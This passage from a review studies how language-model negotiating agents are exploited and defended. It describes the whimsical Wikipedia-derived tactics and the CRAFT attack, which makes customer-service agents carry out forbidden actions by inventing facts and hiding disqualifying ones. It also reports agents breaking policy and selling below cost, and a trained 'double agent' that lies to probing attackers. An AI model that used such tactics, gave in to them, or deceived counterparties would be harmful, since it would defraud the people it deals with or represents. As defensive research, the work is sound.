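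Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best but was also among the models that most favored the first offer. A counterparty can exploit this habit by replying quickly. A quick reply contains nothing suspicious, so even an agent that is very good at spotting hostile text can have this weakness.

### Thirty thousand tactics from Wikipedia

People wrote the manipulative descriptions in that market, so the test covered only tactics that people had thought of. In May 2026, another Microsoft Research group that included several of the same researchers reported a way to generate stranger ones in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026). They had found that a language model asked directly for negotiation tactics produces textbook ones, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. They instead gave a model 2,500 Wikipedia articles and asked it to turn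 each into about 12 tactics, around 30,000 in total.

Some articles were about negotiation or psychology, and others about subjects like ancient trade routes and Soviet history. An article on a mathematical function used in neural networks led to a tactic in which the buyer claims that its payment software can't calculate a higher price. Other tactics involved imaginary treaties, made-up emergencies and role-play.

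GPT-5 then used the tactics as a buyer in a small market for coffee beans. The seller has ten beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 leaves both better off, and they have five turns to agree on a price. Huang and colleagues counted a loss whenever an agent accepted a deal that was worse for it than walking away, which for the seller means a price below $4.

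| Seller | Negotiations in which the seller took a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

When GPT-5 bought from a copy of itself without any tactics, all 1,000 negotiations ended at prices that suited both sides. If the true loss rate had been 0.5% there too, 1,000 negotiations without a loss would happen less than 1% of the time. So the tactics, or something that came with them, probably caused GPT-5's losses.

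The rates are averages over the whole pool of tactics. A rate of 0.5% is one negotiation in 200, though Huang and colleagues write that the tactics "consistently compromised even frontier models". It could mean that about 150 of the 30,000 tactics work on GPT-5 every time, or that all of them work once in 200 tries. In the first case, an attacker who finds the 150 can take money from every GPT-5 seller it meets. In the second, no tactic works better than the others, so the attacker just has to keep trying. Only repeated trials of the tactics that succeeded would show which case is closer to the truth. Microsoft has since built a step of this kind into a test suite for agents. Users can generate whimsical tactics and validate them against a model of their choice, according to the suite's documentation, *Generating data*.

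### What counts as a loss

Suppose a tactic persuades the seller to accept $4.10 a bean instead of $6. At $6 the buyer can afford five beans, and each side gains $10. At $4.10 the buyer can afford seven and gains $27.30, while the seller gains 70 cents. The tactic has cost the seller $9.30, but this doesn't count as a loss in the experiment because the price is still above $4. Selling one bean for $3.90 does count as a loss, although it leaves the seller only 10 cents worse off than making no sale.

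The loss rates could therefore miss most of the damage. Newer models also tend to do badly within the range that suits both sides. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, buyers running on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed nearly every deal but got almost none of the gain, even from ordinary sellers. But a loss rate also leaves out the negotiations in which a strange story put the seller off and the buyer got nothing. To judge whether a tactic is worth using, an attacker needs its average gain over all negotiations, including the failures.

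### Does unfamiliarity explain the failures?

Huang and colleagues hypothesize that the tactics work because they rarely appear in training. Models learn from text about how people get fooled, human raters decide what counts as a threat, and human testers try attacks they can imagine, so models are prepared for tactics that work on people. When a tactic would fool no person, the model has no practiced response, and its habit of being helpful leads it to play along.

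The hypothesis implies that familiar tactics should fail. Huang and colleagues report that models held firm against extreme opening offers, strategic concessions and appeals to authority, but they give no loss rate for these tactics to compare with the rate for whimsical ones. The buyer in the control games had no tactics, while the whimsical buyers often combined their stories with very low offers. Any stubborn buyer with a low offer might have caused a few losses. In the Yale tournament, GPT-4.1 sometimes sold below its own cost to o3, which used no strange stories.

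Some evidence suggests that familiar pressure tactics, such as begging and insults, work too. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Qwen3-30B acted as a buyer and captured about 15% of the available gain from a begging seller and 5% from an insulting one. After training in negotiation, it captured 70% and 50%. The untrained model may also bargain poorly with polite sellers, so begging and insults may not have caused its low scores.

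Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. They find that frontier models routinely give up contested positions after limited resistance, and they attribute this to training that rewards agreeable, open and cooperative behavior. On this account, any steady pressure would work, even without a strange story. In their experiments, a model with 4 billion parameters opened below its target price in only 3% of its purchases before negotiation training, compared with 78% after. The untrained model was therefore barely bargaining even before anyone pressed it.

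Weakness at the task could also explain much of the pattern. If a buyer says its software can't pay more than $3, a seller who values a bean at $4 should refuse even if the claim is true. The seller only has to compare two numbers, so it doesn't need to recognize the story as a trick. A small model that often fails to apply its own price limit would lose money with or without the story, which fits the 17.1% for Qwen3-4B. Weakness is a less convincing explanation for some other tactics. A buyer who says that a coming crisis will make the beans worthless disputes the $4 valuation itself, and a seller that believed the claim would be right to sell cheaply.

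Researchers could separate these explanations by having buyers make the same series of low offers with a familiar argument, a whimsical one or none. If only the whimsical version caused extra losses, that would support the hypothesis. If all three did equally well, the low offers would be responsible. The claim that people would dismiss the stories also needs testing, because no human sellers took part.

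### When the attacker knows the rules

An attacker who knows how the target is supposed to decide can plan one story instead of trying thousands. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, using customer-service agents for an imaginary airline. The agents were given tools for changing bookings and a set of company rules, such as which tickets a customer may cancel. The researchers selected 20 requests that the rules forbid and tried each one four times, counting an attempt as successful if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

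The CRAFT system divides the work among several language model agents. One picks out the rules relevant to the request. Another invents a situation in which the rules would allow the request, and a third lists true facts that the user should avoid mentioning. The last holds the conversation. The table shows results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, playing both the user and the airline's agent.

| How the user behaved | Successful attempts | Requests that succeeded at least once in four tries |
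|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85% |
| Appealed to emotion | 50.0% | 65% |
| Used prompt injection | 47.5% | 70% |
| Kept insisting | 47.5% | 65% |
| Simply asked | 42.5% | 60% |
| Used a well-known jailbreak (a prompt meant to switch off a model's restrictions) | 35.0% | 50% |

The agent was already unreliable, since simply asking worked 42.5% of the time. CRAFT raised the success rate by 27.5 percentage points, to 70.0%. Without the component that analyzes the rules, success fell to 55.0%, so knowing the rules accounted for about half of the improvement. Planning the story mattered more, since success fell to 46.6% without it. Each figure comes from only 80 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little.

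CRAFT succeeded largely by giving the agent false information and leaving out facts that would have disqualified the request. It used the rules to choose which facts to invent and which to hide, and needed no information about the model behind the agent.

Nakash and colleagues ran a similar test with a shop whose agents had to verify a customer's identity before acting. CRAFT succeeded in 2.5% of attempts when GPT-4o ran both the attacker and the shop's agent, but in 31.7% when GPT-4o attacked an agent running on Qwen2.5. GPT-4o could evidently follow a rule with a single clear step more easily than the airline's conditions.

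CRAFT had the full text of the rules from the start and did not adjust its plan after a failed attempt. An attacker that also reused tactics that worked could presumably do better, and one that had to guess the rules would probably do worse. Reminding the airline's agent of the relevant rules before every reply lowered CRAFT's success rate, but on average across five models, more than 80% of requests still succeeded at least once in four tries.

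### Do the tactics work on other models?

An attacker that can't run a copy of its target has to practice on something else, and what works there may not work on the target. In Go, the adversary's exact play carried over poorly. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which play better than people. It also won 2.5% against the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues built later. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and a player that weak would normally win no games against such programs.

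The strategy itself transferred much better. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to set up the ring by hand. Without a computer's help, the researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server and also beat Leela Zero. Other people have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo and two more programs. The adversary had tuned its moves to KataGo and looked ahead by predicting KataGo's replies, so its predictions were wrong for any other opponent. A person could adapt the same plan to the opponent's moves.

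A tactic that mostly fails against a new target can still be a good starting point for another search. Training the original adversary further against the vision transformer raised its win rate from 2.5% to 78%, although it faced a version that looked much further ahead.

Nakash and colleagues also tested CRAFT across models, using the same five as attackers and as airline agents. CRAFT raised the success rate, averaged over attackers, against every target. The gains ranged from 11 points against DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to 20 points against Llama 3.3. Since all five agents had the same company rules, a method that exploits those rules should work against all of them. The gain also depended on the attacker. When GPT-4o-mini attacked GPT-4o, CRAFT gained only 5 points over simply asking.

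There is less evidence from the language model markets. Bansal and colleagues found a preference for the first offer in every model they tested, so a business could exploit it without knowing which model it faced. Their manipulative descriptions worked on some models but hardly at all on others. The whimsical tactics caused losses for all three sellers, but at rates that differed by a factor of more than 80. Huang and colleagues don't report whether the same tactics worked against each seller.

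A researcher could easily check this by trying the tactics that repeatedly beat Qwen3-4B on GPT-5. If GPT-5 took a loss in about 0.5% of those negotiations, as it did with the whole pool, success against the small model would not predict success against the larger one. A much higher rate would mean that an attacker could search with little compute on a small open model and use the results against a stronger agent it can't copy. The researcher should also vary the seller's instructions, because a tactic that works only when the seller values its beans at $4 is of little use against a counterparty whose limit is private.

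## Which policies can be exploited and which cannot

How much an attacker can gain by searching for tactics depends on the policy it faces. Some policies lose nothing even to an opponent that knows them completely. Game theorists can identify these policies exactly in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Bargaining is harder to judge because both sides can gain, and an agent sometimes does better if the other side can predict it.

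### Exploitability

In matching pennies, one of the games from the ShapeLLM experiments, the matcher wins 1 point from the other player if the two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. This is a *zero-sum game*, meaning the two payoffs always add up to zero. A two-player zero-sum game has a *value*, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In matching pennies the value is 0.

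A policy's exploitability in such a game is the game's value minus the policy's worst-case payoff. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, write it as

ex(σ₁) = max [v₁ − u₁(σ₁, σ₂)]

where v₁ is the game's value to the first player, u₁ is that player's average payoff, and the maximum runs over every policy σ₂ that the opponent could use.

Suppose the player who wants the coins to differ shows heads 70% of the time. The matcher's best response is to show heads every time, which wins 1 point in 70% of rounds and loses 1 in the other 30%, for an average of 0.4 per round. The first player's worst-case payoff is −0.4, so its exploitability is 0.4. A player that picks heads or tails at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, but it also gains nothing from an opponent who favors one side.

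A policy's results against ordinary opponents are a poor guide to how exploitable it is. Johanson and colleagues had a near-equilibrium poker program play a weak program named A60, and the near-equilibrium program won 0.093 small bets per hand. A program built to exploit A60 won 2.17 small bets per hand, nearly three times what a player loses by folding every hand.

When a game is too large to search completely, researchers can estimate exploitability by training an opponent against a frozen copy of the policy, as they did with KataGo. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues used this method in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) to test Solly, their program for playing small versions of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about the digits in the players' hidden hands. In the two-player game, Solly won 60% of hands against GPT-4.1, 55% against o3 and 48% against expert human players. A small neural network trained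 only to beat Solly won 56% of its hands against it. Such an estimate is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more.

Dewey and colleagues also note that equilibrium policies lose their worst-case guarantee when there are three or more players. Any two players can then hurt a third, on purpose or by mistake.

### Counterparties that want their own gain

Outside zero-sum games, the worst case often doesn't matter much, because a counterparty that hurts the agent may also hurt itself. Any buyer can leave a seller with no gain by walking away, so no seller can guarantee itself more than zero. The halfway seller from earlier therefore does as well in the worst case as any other. But a buyer who values the item has no reason to walk away from a good price.

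*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) uses exploitability as its measure for zero-sum games. For other games, it uses the agent's payoff against an opponent that maximizes its own payoff. The two measures can give conflicting results, as in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Policy | Points in the worst case | Points against an opponent that maximizes its own score |
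|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 27 |

Tit-for-tat does slightly worse in the worst case, because a constant defector exploits its cooperation in the first round. But an opponent that wants points for itself will cooperate with tit-for-tat until the last round, as in the earlier ten-round example.

An agent may not want to ignore the worst case completely, since some counterparties are malicious or make mistakes. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) assumes that, with a certain probability, each opponent does whatever is worst for the agent, and otherwise plays a best response.

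### Exploiting an opponent safely

An agent that exploits another's habit usually becomes exploitable itself. If the matcher always shows heads against a player who shows heads 70% of the time, it gains 0.4 per round on average. But if the other player notices and switches to tails, the matcher loses 1 per round. Showing heads only 75% of the time would reduce the matcher's average gain to 0.2 per round and its potential average loss to 0.5.

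In matching pennies, the expected gain is always 40% of the risk. In poker, the gain can be larger relative to the risk, because a player can target some of its opponent's mistakes without becoming very exploitable. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) proposed choosing the most profitable policy among those whose exploitability is at most ε. Johanson and colleagues found a practical way to compute such policies, which they call the *restricted Nash response*. They solve a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the agent's model of it with probability *p* and can otherwise play however it likes. The solution is an ordinary equilibrium policy when *p* is 0 and a best response to the model when *p* is 1. In between, the agent exploits the opponent's predicted mistakes while allowing for errors in the prediction.

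The table shows winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. Johanson and colleagues chose *p* so that the restricted response would have an exploitability of about 100 on this scale.

| Player | Against A60 | Average against seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A60 | 2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 7 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 51 |

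The best response lost to every program except A60. The restricted response won almost three-quarters less than the best response against A60, but it roughly broke even against the others.

An agent that learns about its opponent during play can set *p* according to the evidence. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a poker-playing system that does this. The system counts how often the opponent takes each action in 12 groups of similar situations. It treats a difference from the equilibrium frequency as real only when the difference is large enough to keep the chance of any false alarm in a match to at most 5%. It then computes restricted responses at different levels of *p*. Before using a response, it calculates the most that any opponent could win against it, and rejects the response if that amount exceeds a preset limit. An error in the opponent model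 can therefore reduce the system's winnings, but it can't push the expected loss above the limit.

In Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker, a restricted response with *p* at 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain against one opponent, with only 6% of the best response's exploitability. Flipping a coin between an equilibrium policy and a best response works much less well. In Li and Huang's comparison, a mixture of this kind had an exploitability of 2.04 chips per hand, compared with 0.15 for their system. The mixture is so exploitable because an opponent can take full advantage of the best response whenever the coin picks it.

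The guarantee depends on calculating the best reply exactly, which requires going through every way the game could go. No one can do that for a negotiation in free text. The system also needs enough data, and in a larger version of Leduc hold'em, short matches often ended before it could confirm an opponent's habit.

An agent that plays the same opponent repeatedly can also risk its earlier winnings. Ganzfried and Sandholm developed algorithms based on this idea in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), they had earlier conjectured that no agent could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. Their algorithms track "gifts", which are choices that leave the opponent worse off even when the agent plays an equilibrium policy. The agent can then use a policy whose exploitability is no greater than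 its accumulated gains.

Matching pennies contains no gifts. An agent that plays at random expects to earn 0 whatever the opponent does, so the 70% player gives it no points to risk. If the opponent also had a third option that gave the agent 1 point, and used it once, the agent could then risk showing heads for one round. At worst it would lose the point it received, and against the 70% player it would expect to gain 0.4. Points that an agent wins by luck while playing at random don't count as gifts, because it could just as easily have lost them.

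The rule also protects the agent from an opponent that plays badly on purpose to lure it into a risky policy. On average, the opponent can't win back more than it gave away.

### How much an optimizer can take from a learner

A counterparty can exploit the way an agent learns, even though the agent may have no fixed habit to exploit. Theorists measure learning by *regret*, which is how much more the agent would have earned per round by always playing the best single action, given what the other side did. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose regret shrinks toward zero over a long game, whatever the other side does.

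*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much an opponent, called the optimizer, can earn if it knows that it faces a no-regret learner. The benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, which is what the optimizer would earn by publicly committing to a policy and letting the learner choose its best response.

Under mild assumptions about the game, the optimizer can earn about as much per round from any no-regret learner as it could by committing to a policy in advance. It plays roughly that policy and waits for the learner to adjust. It can't earn more in a zero-sum game, or in a game where the learner has only two actions. But Deng and colleagues found a game where the learner has three actions and the optimizer can earn more from *mean-based* learners, which nearly always choose whatever would have earned the most so far. Several standard no-regret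 algorithms are mean-based. In each cell, the optimizer's payoff comes first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value of this game is 0. The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0.

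Suppose the optimizer and the learner play 1,000 rounds, and the optimizer plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The next table shows the total that each of the learner's actions would have earned by the end.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Has been playing Left |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Switches to Right |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | Has been playing Right |

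Mid is the learner's best reply during the second half, but the learner doesn't choose it because of its poor record in the first half. The learner instead plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each, which averages 0.99 per round over the whole game. The learner ends with a total of 0 and has no regret, because no single action would have earned more over all 1,000 rounds.

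*Swap regret* is a stricter standard. For each action the learner played, it measures how much more a different action would have earned in the same rounds. This learner would have earned 495 more by playing Mid whenever it played Right, so its swap regret is high. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that a no-swap-regret algorithm starts collecting fresh data about Right when it switches to Right. It soon detects that Mid does better in those rounds, so the trick fails.

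Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round from a no-swap-regret learner in the long run. When such a learner plays an action in many rounds, that action is close to a best response to the optimizer's average behavior in those rounds. The optimizer could have committed to that average behavior in advance, so it can't have earned more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves a converse, that against any learner that doesn't keep its swap regret low, an optimizer can earn substantially more than the Stackelberg value in some game.

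The cap can take a long time to take effect. In one of Hartline's examples, the learner loses very little by choosing the wrong action, while the optimizer gains a lot. If the learner loses 0.01 and the optimizer gains 1 from each mistake, an average regret of 0.005 allows the optimizer to gain 0.5 per round.

Learners are also harder to protect in negotiation than in these games, because each side usually has private information, such as its reservation price. Hartline notes that learners in such games need stronger conditions than low swap regret. He also describes a 2018 result showing that a seller who repeatedly sets prices for a mean-based buyer with a private valuation can capture the entire gain from trade.

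The optimizer's guarantee weakens when it faces several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the optimizer earns less than its Stackelberg value.

A deployed language model has none of these guarantees. An agent that records the average result of each tactic and picks the best would behave much like a mean-based learner. A counterparty could build up a good record for one of the agent's tactics and then change its own behavior, as the optimizer does when it switches from Top to Bottom.

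### When being predictable helps

A no-swap-regret learner is hard to manipulate, but it also fails to cooperate when cooperation would earn more. Regret is calculated with the other player's moves held fixed, so it leaves out how the learner's moves affect what the other player does next. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more against a fixed move. The learner therefore ends up defecting even against tit-for-tat, and earns 1 per round instead of the 3 it could have earned by cooperating.

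Tit-for-tat does well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because its opponent can predict that it will answer a defection with a defection. An opponent also can't get far ahead of it. After defecting against a cooperative move, the opponent leads by 5 points, but tit-for-tat then defects until the opponent cooperates, which gives the 5 points back. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) studies in which other games an opponent can never lead tit-for-tat by more than the largest payoff difference in a single round. Copying the opponent's last move fails badly in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent that knows it faces a copier can win every round.

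Predictability can also discourage threats. Suppose a buyer says it will pay 45 or leave. A seller with a floor of 40 gains 5 by giving in, but if buyers know the seller gives in, all of them will make the same threat. Now suppose the seller always refuses to go below 65, and buyers know this. Buyers who care about the item pay 65, and the seller gains 25. If a share *x* of buyers leave anyway, the seller averages 25 × (1 − *x*), which is more than 5 as long as *x* is below 80%.

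A policy of refusing to give in to threats only works if buyers learn of it before they choose whether to threaten, and if the seller actually follows it. An announcement isn't enough, because a seller that would give in can make the same announcement. Some of the language models described earlier sold below cost under pressure, so a buyer would have good reason to test whether they follow the policy they announce.

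A seller that can truly commit gets the Stackelberg value. If it knows that the buyer values the item at 90, it can fix the price at 89 and gain 49 of the 50 points. If it doesn't know the buyer's valuation, it loses some sales by committing to a price. When every valuation between 40 and 90 is equally likely, the best fixed price is 65. Half the buyers then refuse, even though they value the item more than the seller does, and the seller gains 12.5 points on average. Commitments by both sides can also prevent a deal. A seller that will never go below 80 and a buyer that will never pay more than 50 won't trade, even though both would gain from any price between 40 and 90.

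The halfway seller was as predictable as a seller with a fixed price, but it could be exploited because a buyer's best response to its policy was to hold out. Predictability helps an agent when the best response to its policy is also good for the agent.

### Repairing the halfway seller

The halfway seller lowers its ask from 100 even if the buyer doesn't move. One way to fix this is to have the seller lower its ask only by as much as the buyer raises its offer. A buyer that opens at 50 and never moves no longer gets the item for 50. It has to raise its offer to get a deal, and the two meet at 75.

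The remaining weakness is the opening offer. If the buyer opens at *b* and both sides concede equally, they meet at (100 + *b*)/2. For example, a buyer who opens at 20 meets the seller at 60.

| Buyer's opening offer | Price where they meet | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 15 | 35 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The buyer can save about 2.5 more points by stopping just before the two offers meet, because the seller accepts once the gap is under 5. The repair still helps the seller, who gains at least 7.5 points against a buyer who plays the best response, compared with about 1 point before the repair.

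A seller that matches the buyer's concessions can also be exploited if it ignores reductions in the buyer's offer. The buyer can repeatedly drop from 50 to 20, go back up to 50, and collect a concession of 30. The seller can prevent this by matching only increases above the buyer's highest offer so far.

The seller could deal with low openings by ignoring any increase below 50. A buyer who opened at 20 would then have to climb to 50 before the seller moved, and they would meet at 75. But a buyer who values the item at 60 can't pay 75, so this seller loses a sale that could have left both sides better off. The seller can't tell this buyer from one who values the item at 90 and is pretending to have less to spend. Any rule that is firm with the second buyer will also turn away some buyers like the first.

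### Programs that can read each other

A program could make its commitment visible by showing its code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it chooses a move. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both then earn 3. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, although it never is in the ordinary one-round game.

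This program is fragile because a single-character difference makes it defect. Caspar Oesterheld published a more robust version in 2019. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, but the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that simply cooperates, so both programs cooperate. An opponent earns 3 by cooperating with this program but only 1 + 4ε on average by defecting, which is 1.2 if ε is 5%.

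Language model agents normally can't see each other's instructions or private context. A principal could publish its agent's model and prompt, but the counterparty would also need proof that the agent runs on them. And publishing a policy only helps if the counterparty's best response to it suits the principal. For example, if the original halfway seller published its rule and its floor, every buyer would open at 41.

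### Training agents to reciprocate

An agent can also learn to reciprocate through training. Piche and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to exploit a frozen GPT-OSS-120B in a game about dividing ten coins per round. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the better rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 to the other, and neither agent sees the other's hand until the round ends. The same training failed against agents that had learned through *Advantage Alignment*.

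Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximize their own points, and all of them became greedy. In the coin game, they honestly told each other their hands and then claimed all the coins for themselves.

Advantage Alignment changes what the training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a move's *advantage* is how much better things turned out after the move than a baseline. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. For agent 1's move in round *t*, Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's own advantage A¹ₜ with

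A¹ₜ + βγ × A²ₜ × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

Here A²ₜ is agent 2's advantage in the same round, and the sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*. The sum is a running score of how well agent 1 has been doing, and γ, a number below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The number β sets the strength of the added term. Training favors moves that help agent 2 when agent 1 has been doing well, and moves that hurt agent 2 when agent 1 has been doing badly.

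For example, suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and a generous move has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2. If agent 1's advantage in the only earlier round was 2, the added term is 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 × 2 = 4.86. The total is 3.86, so the generous move becomes more likely. If agent 1's earlier advantage was −2, the total is −5.86, and the move becomes less likely.

The formula assumes that the other agent tends to choose actions it expects to be rewarded for. An agent that returns good treatment raises the reward the other can expect for treating it well. The method is a form of opponent shaping, like LOLA, but it needs no second derivatives, so it is practical for language models. Training requires both agents' advantages, but the finished agent doesn't need information about the other's rewards.

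The table shows average points per round in the coin game. The cooperative agents had trained to maximize the two agents' combined points.

| Agent | Opponent | Agent's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
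| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy agent earns 50.6 from a cooperative agent but only 30.0 from one trained with Advantage Alignment. When Piche and colleagues trained a new model to maximize its own points against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, it learned to cooperate with them. But the Advantage Alignment agents aren't purely fair, since they took more than half of the gain when playing with unconditional cooperators.

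Frozen GPT-OSS-120B, running at low reasoning effort, lacked this kind of defense. In one exchange, it accepted a false claim about which hand was better after reasoning about arithmetic but not about whether the other agent might be lying. Exploiting such models also takes little computing or money. Training against GPT-5 nano took about 56 hours on one GPU and $300 in model usage fees.

Piche and colleagues also tried telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rule is simple, but didn't produce reliable cooperation in the coin game or in a game where players divide several kinds of items without exchanging messages. In those games, an agent first has to work out what counts as a defection.

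The training is not yet reliable. In the coin game, two of eight runs ended with greedy agents. The average of 41.6 includes these runs, so the six successful ones must have averaged about 46. When the researchers removed the added term from the formula, every run ended with greedy agents. They also tried the method on another model, Olmo 3 7B, with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 training steps, and the model's output became malformed.

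The failed attempt to exploit these agents is encouraging, but like the test of Solly, it gives only a lower bound on their exploitability. The attacker used ordinary reinforcement learning. A different method or a longer search might find a weakness it missed, as new adversaries found weaknesses in KataGo's defenses.

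## Defenses for agents that deal with unknown agents

Nobody can compute a provably safe policy for a negotiation in free text, so a principal has to combine partial defenses. Some make an agent harder to model or steer. Others limit what it can agree to, or change the rules of the market where agents meet.

### Withholding private limits

An agent can avoid stating its reservation price, but language models often reveal it through their offers. In one negotiation from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a buyer running on Qwen3-30B had a budget of $56 for a product listed at $70. It opened at $50 and jumped to $56 as soon as the seller asked for $60. A seller that knows the model opens close to its budget can estimate that budget from the first offer. After training, the same model opened at $10, which reveals much less about its budget.

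How much an agent gains by hiding its limit depends on the counterparty. In the grocery negotiations described earlier, ordinary models did worse with access to the other side's limit, but a buyer trained to maximize its profit did much better with it. An agent that deals with unknown agents can't tell which kind it is facing, so it should not reveal its limit.

Some models disguise what they want without being told to. Liang and Xu classified each message from the buyers in their supply-chain game. Buyers with high demand posed as buyers with low demand in 13.8% of their turns, compared with 1.3% for buyers whose demand really was low. The strongest models did this more often than the weakest (11.1% of turns compared with 4.5%). However, they did it least when the buyer was much less patient than the seller, which is where the theory predicts the most posing, so the habit looks more like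 a general bargaining style than a calculated defense.

Two agents that hide everything from each other can't find trades that help both. An agent can reduce this problem by saying which terms matter most to it but not how much it would pay for them. A skilled counterparty may still charge more for those terms.

An agent can also randomize to be harder to predict. In matching pennies this protects it completely, but in bargaining it doesn't fix a bad rule. Suppose the halfway seller flips a coin each round and lowers its ask only on heads. A buyer that keeps offering 50 then waits about eight rounds instead of four, but still gets the item for 50. Randomizing would help this seller only if the buyer lost something by waiting.

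### Misleading an agent that probes

An agent can also feed false information to a counterparty trying to extract a secret. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) call such a defender a double agent in *Playing Along*. In their game, an attacker wants to know an employee's division, department and team. Both sides know the company's structure. In the hard cases, the attacker already knows part of the answer, but the defender doesn't know which part. If the defender says Diana works in sales and the attacker knows she works in operations, the attacker loses trust and eventually leaves.

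The defender succeeds if the attacker ends the conversation confident in a wrong answer and has learned nothing new that is true. The attacker runs on Gemini 3 Flash.

| Defender | Success in hard cases | Success in all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, told to refuse | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, told to model the attacker and mislead it | 13.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4, same instructions | 26.7% | 51.1% |
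| Gemini 3 Pro, same instructions | 34.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 42.4% | 51.3% |

Reinforcement learning made the small model better than both larger ones in the hard cases, though Gemini 3 Pro still did best overall. The training rewarded the model for fooling the attacker and for correctly estimating what the attacker already knew. Rewarding only correct estimates raised success in the hard cases from 13.2% to 40.6%. A better model of the other side helped here, although in many bargaining experiments it did not lead to a better deal.

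The trained defender mostly did worse against tougher attackers. Its success rate in hard cases fell to 31.2% against an attacker that asked the same question from several angles, compared with 35.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Against an attacker that pretended to know more than it did, the trained defender succeeded 34.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20.8%.

These figures measure how often the attacker leaves with a false belief, not how often the secret stays safe. A defender that refuses to answer therefore scores close to zero, even if it reveals nothing. Xiao and colleagues argue that attackers learn from a refusal that they have met a defense, so they come back with a stronger method. That may be true of someone hunting for personal data, but buyers expect sellers not to state their lowest price, so a refusal is less likely to alert them.

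The stronger objection is that this defense relies on lying. In the game, the other side is always hostile, so some other system would have to identify hostile agents. In an open market, most questions come from honest counterparties, and an agent that lies to all of them harms people who did nothing wrong. Such an agent would also break rules such as Anthropic's requirement that Claude be honest with the other party in a negotiation. Xiao and colleagues take no position on whether models should mislead other agents, and they acknowledge that attackers could use the same training.

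### How well agents stand up for their principals

Even an agent that reveals nothing can give in too easily. Microsoft Research released SocialReasoning-Bench in May 2026 to measure how well an agent represents its principal when the other side wants something different.

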